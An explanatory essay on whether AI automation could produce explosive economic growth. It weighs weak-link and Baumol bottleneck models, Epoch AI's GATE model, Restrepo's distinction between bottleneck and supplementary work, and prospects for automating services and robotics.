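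No official statistics measure what fraction of tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

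Jones and Tonetti warned in their January draft that these estimates were the key "weak link" in the results. In the March draft, they tested what would happen if the true automation rate were half as high. Their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 in private business, and from 3.8 to −1.0 in the software industry. Because these are minimum estimates, the true gap could be larger, but the data would no longer show that machines had improved much faster than people.

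Even the minimum depends on the further assumption that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task still left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines. The assumption is plausible, but they have not yet tested it.

Halving the automation rate in the approximate formula would also change the forecast, lowering Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth from 19% to about 1.3% a year.

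## Could AI remove the bottleneck?

Weak links limit growth only while they improve slowly. Many of them are in services, where AI has started to do work that only people could do before. If AI can do enough of that work, or if growth does not depend on the rest, they may limit growth much less than the weak-link models suggest.

### Automating services

The large share of services in the economy slows growth while their productivity stagnates, but that same share would increase growth if AI made services more productive. Goods make up 16.3% of American output, so a 10% productivity gain in goods production adds about 1.6% to total output. The same gain in services, including government, adds about 8.4%.

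Spending would then shift towards goods, where productivity would now be growing more slowly, but the shift would take a long time to matter. If productivity grew 5% a year in services and not at all in goods, and the elasticity of substitution σ between them were 0.5, services would still account for about 76% of spending after 20 years, compared with 84% today.

So far, AI does parts of service jobs more often than whole ones. In an August 2026 survey included in *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports by the research group Epoch AI, one in five American workers said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. In another evaluation, workers judged AI's output on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI's estimated success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the third quarter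 of 2025.

Much service work is not text-based, however. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. The five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only about 13% of occupations. Most jobs therefore include something that software alone cannot do, such as lifting a patient or inspecting a roof. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that when AI takes over the other tasks, the remaining human tasks can become more valuable.

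People may also keep doing some work after machines can do it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, mention laws that could bar AI from working in courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. They also discuss work that people value because a person does it. Computers have long played better chess than any human, yet the best human players still earn a living from tournaments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that checking AI's output could become the new bottleneck if AI produces far more than people can verify.

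If 10% of knowledge work has to stay human and nothing can replace it, the output of knowledge work can increase at most tenfold. If 30% does, the limit is little more than threefold. *AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that published estimates of the fraction that must stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, which do not measure the minimum human work required.

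Resistance could keep the fraction high. The growth economist Ben Jones, quoted in AEI's *The End of Work*, expects owners of older capital and workers with older skills to try to block changes that would make their capital or skills worthless. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such resistance would last. Their closest historical parallel is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until its repeal in the 1840s. But that ban tried to keep technology from foreigners. A medical licensing rule is easier to enforce because regulators can easily observe hospitals and their patients.

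### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Even if a good deal of work stays human, growth could be very fast until the economy reaches the limit which that work imposes. Erdil and Besiroglu made this argument in 2023, when both worked at Epoch AI. Their formula is the one given earlier for infinitely productive AI when displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If f is the fraction of tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

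(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti applied the formula to a third of the economy's costs, using the version in which workers stay put. Erdil and Besiroglu considered cases in which AI takes over 75% to 95% of tasks, and the results are far larger. The table shows output under both versions as a multiple of its starting level.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.6, workers stay put | σ = 0.6, workers move |
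|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 8 | 32 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 32 | 316 |

Whether such a gain counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. At 30% a year, output rises eightfold in about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu get an eightfold rise when people still do a quarter of tasks and σ is one third, and they say this would be enough for explosive growth if it happened within a decade. They also concede that this combination could quite plausibly prevent explosive growth. Both statements can be true only if automation may take much longer than a decade, which they admit is possible.

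They also acknowledged that the calculation lacked good evidence on f and that AI's output on automated tasks would not really be unlimited. By their estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They concluded that, if AI became able to do nearly all work, explosive growth this century was about as likely as not.

Epoch AI later built a fuller model, described in *GATE* (2025). In this model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase the computing power available to AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger fraction of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each task. These workers' output then funds more investment.

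GATE represents bottlenecks with a substitution parameter, ρ, set at −0.65 by default. Since the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ), this means a σ of about 0.6 between tasks, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use for most of their results. GATE's default comes from economy-wide estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Such estimates tend to overstate the σ between tasks, so the default probably makes bottlenecks too weak.

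The results surprised the model's own developers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it can do between 50% and 70%. They then added three frictions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
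- Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones.

With all three in place, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that Baumol effects were weaker than they had expected. They also reported that bottlenecks much stricter than the default usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

Most of this speed in the model comes from how quickly AI takes over new tasks. Suppose automation stopped at 30% of tasks. With GATE's σ, even unlimited AI output on those tasks would raise total output by only about 80% before any new investment in buildings and other equipment. That is enough for about three years of growth at 20%. With σ at 0.3, the gain is about 39%, enough for less than two years. Growth can stay above 20% only if AI keeps taking over more tasks, and GATE assumes that it eventually takes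 over all of them. The model can therefore be used to study whether bottlenecks would slow the economy on its way to full automation, but not what happens if people always have to do some of the work.

The model's near-term predictions are also a reason for caution. Its default settings imply growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Adding the first two frictions reduces the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the gap between predicted and actual investment, including expected regulation and the unknown cost of robots, but could not identify the main one. They take the gap partly as a sign that the world is investing too little, although investors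 may instead be aware of obstacles that the model leaves out.

GATE also leaves out things that would speed up growth, such as AI's contribution to research outside computing. Potlogea and Ho concluded that it is hard to justify being nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

### If AI automated only remote work

Epoch AI's estimate for remote work is easier to compare with Jones and Tonetti's results because it does not assume that AI will eventually do everything. It supposes that AI increases the amount of remote work 100- to 1,000-fold and that half of the displaced workers find other jobs. If σ between remote and other work is 0.5, American GDP roughly doubles. If that took a decade, growth would average about 7% a year. If σ is 10, GDP grows more than tenfold.

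The analysis treats 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, but the same calculation with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 gives a gain of about 50%, or 4% a year over a decade. That is still about twice the usual US growth rate, and the extra growth would fade after the transition.

The case for a high σ rests largely on the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020. The argument is that output would have fallen further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. But the tasks that moved online were the ones that suited it best, and the fact that accountants can work from home doesn't show that software can replace bricklayers. Government spending also supported the economy at the time.

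A σ that is high today could also fall. As remote work becomes cheap, industries that can use more of it do so, and the rest make up a larger share of the remaining costs. In one simple model with two industries, σ starts at about 10, but output stalls at about 2.3 times its initial level.

### Work that growth may not need

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo questions whether the work left to humans has to limit growth. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Supplementary work, which an earlier draft called "accessory", can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, the arts and academic economics may be supplementary.

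Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people still did some of this essential work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so its price would rise until automating it was profitable. Output then grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research. People may always do some supplementary work, but it no longer slows growth.

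By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. Output growth at that rate would be just short of explosive.

This might take a long time, however. Restrepo puts current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at 100 million simulated workers by using a lower estimate for the brain and a higher one for hardware. Even that was far short of the world's 3.6 billion workers. A theory about the distant future does not show that bottlenecks will be weak in the 2030s.

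In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that people would remain cheaper at many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that rare materials could limit growth after AI has replaced labour. But they think growth could continue without AI doing all human work, as long as the work it cannot do is supplementary. Their example of work that machines cannot take over is sport, because people pay to see the human struggle.

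Even one bottleneck task that AI could not do would be a more serious problem. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* shows that if AI can never do one essential physical task at any cost, people keep a role in production however much computing power grows. Every task in Jones and Tonetti's model is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, so it matters a great deal whether they are right to treat all tasks alike in their equation.

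### Robots and research aimed at weak links

Charles Jones's examples of work that may resist automation for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Some of these would hold back growth more than others. An economy could grow a great deal with the same number of professional footballers, but probably not with the same number of electricians, unless robots could do the wiring.

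Optimists about robotics expect general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by around 2030. They argue that AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to others, and that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If they are right, the slow historical pace of automation is a poor guide to the next decade, and energy may limit growth before labour does. However, much of their evidence comes from rapid progress on cognitive tests, which does not show that a robot can safely wash a frail patient. The forecast may prove right, but it is the assumption that most needs evidence, and raising σ above 0.3 would not provide that evidence.

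Research could also concentrate on whatever is holding the economy back. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas come from a single stock and raise productivity across all tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. If wiring took a growing share of construction costs, an invention that halved wiring time would become increasingly valuable. The essay also suggests that the model treat digital workers separately and let AI help people with tasks it cannot do alone, but concedes that these changes are much easier to propose than to build in.

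The incentive to remove the bottleneck has existed for decades. As health care and education have taken a growing share of spending, improvements in them have become more valuable, yet measured productivity has still risen slowly in much of both. AI may make improvements easier to find, but the high price of a bottleneck service does not guarantee that any exist.

### Slow growth in a richer economy

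Another reply is that GDP growth may slow down but that this wouldn't matter much, because Baumol's mechanism can bring growth close to zero even in an economy that has become much richer and very different from today's.

Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on care, labour is the only input, and σ is 0.5. If software productivity rises 1,000-fold and care does not improve, output valued at the old prices rises about 32-fold. But nearly all of that increase is extra software, which people value less and less as they get more of it. Modern national accounts update prices along the way, and by that measure output rises about 3.8-fold. If this happens over 20 years, output grows about 7% a year during that period and hardly at all afterwards.

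In this example, the 3.8-fold rise also correctly measures how much better off people are. Erdil and Besiroglu show that GDP tracks consumers' wellbeing exactly in models of this kind. Living standards can therefore be high when growth is slow late in the process, but only because growth was faster earlier. The total gain could be much larger than GDP shows only if the statistics missed something, such as new products or better quality.

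Growth statistics do miss some things. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Epoch AI found a larger gap in an August 2026 report. It says American growth has been about 0.3 points a year higher than reported, because the statistics miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Even an error of that size would be small compared with the 30% annual growth that defines explosive growth.

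Anyone who makes this reply therefore gives up the claim that GDP growth must become explosive, which the weak-link models contradict, but can still argue that drastic change could accompany a modest growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu note that military strength, energy use and chip production could all grow explosively while people's demand for human services held GDP back.
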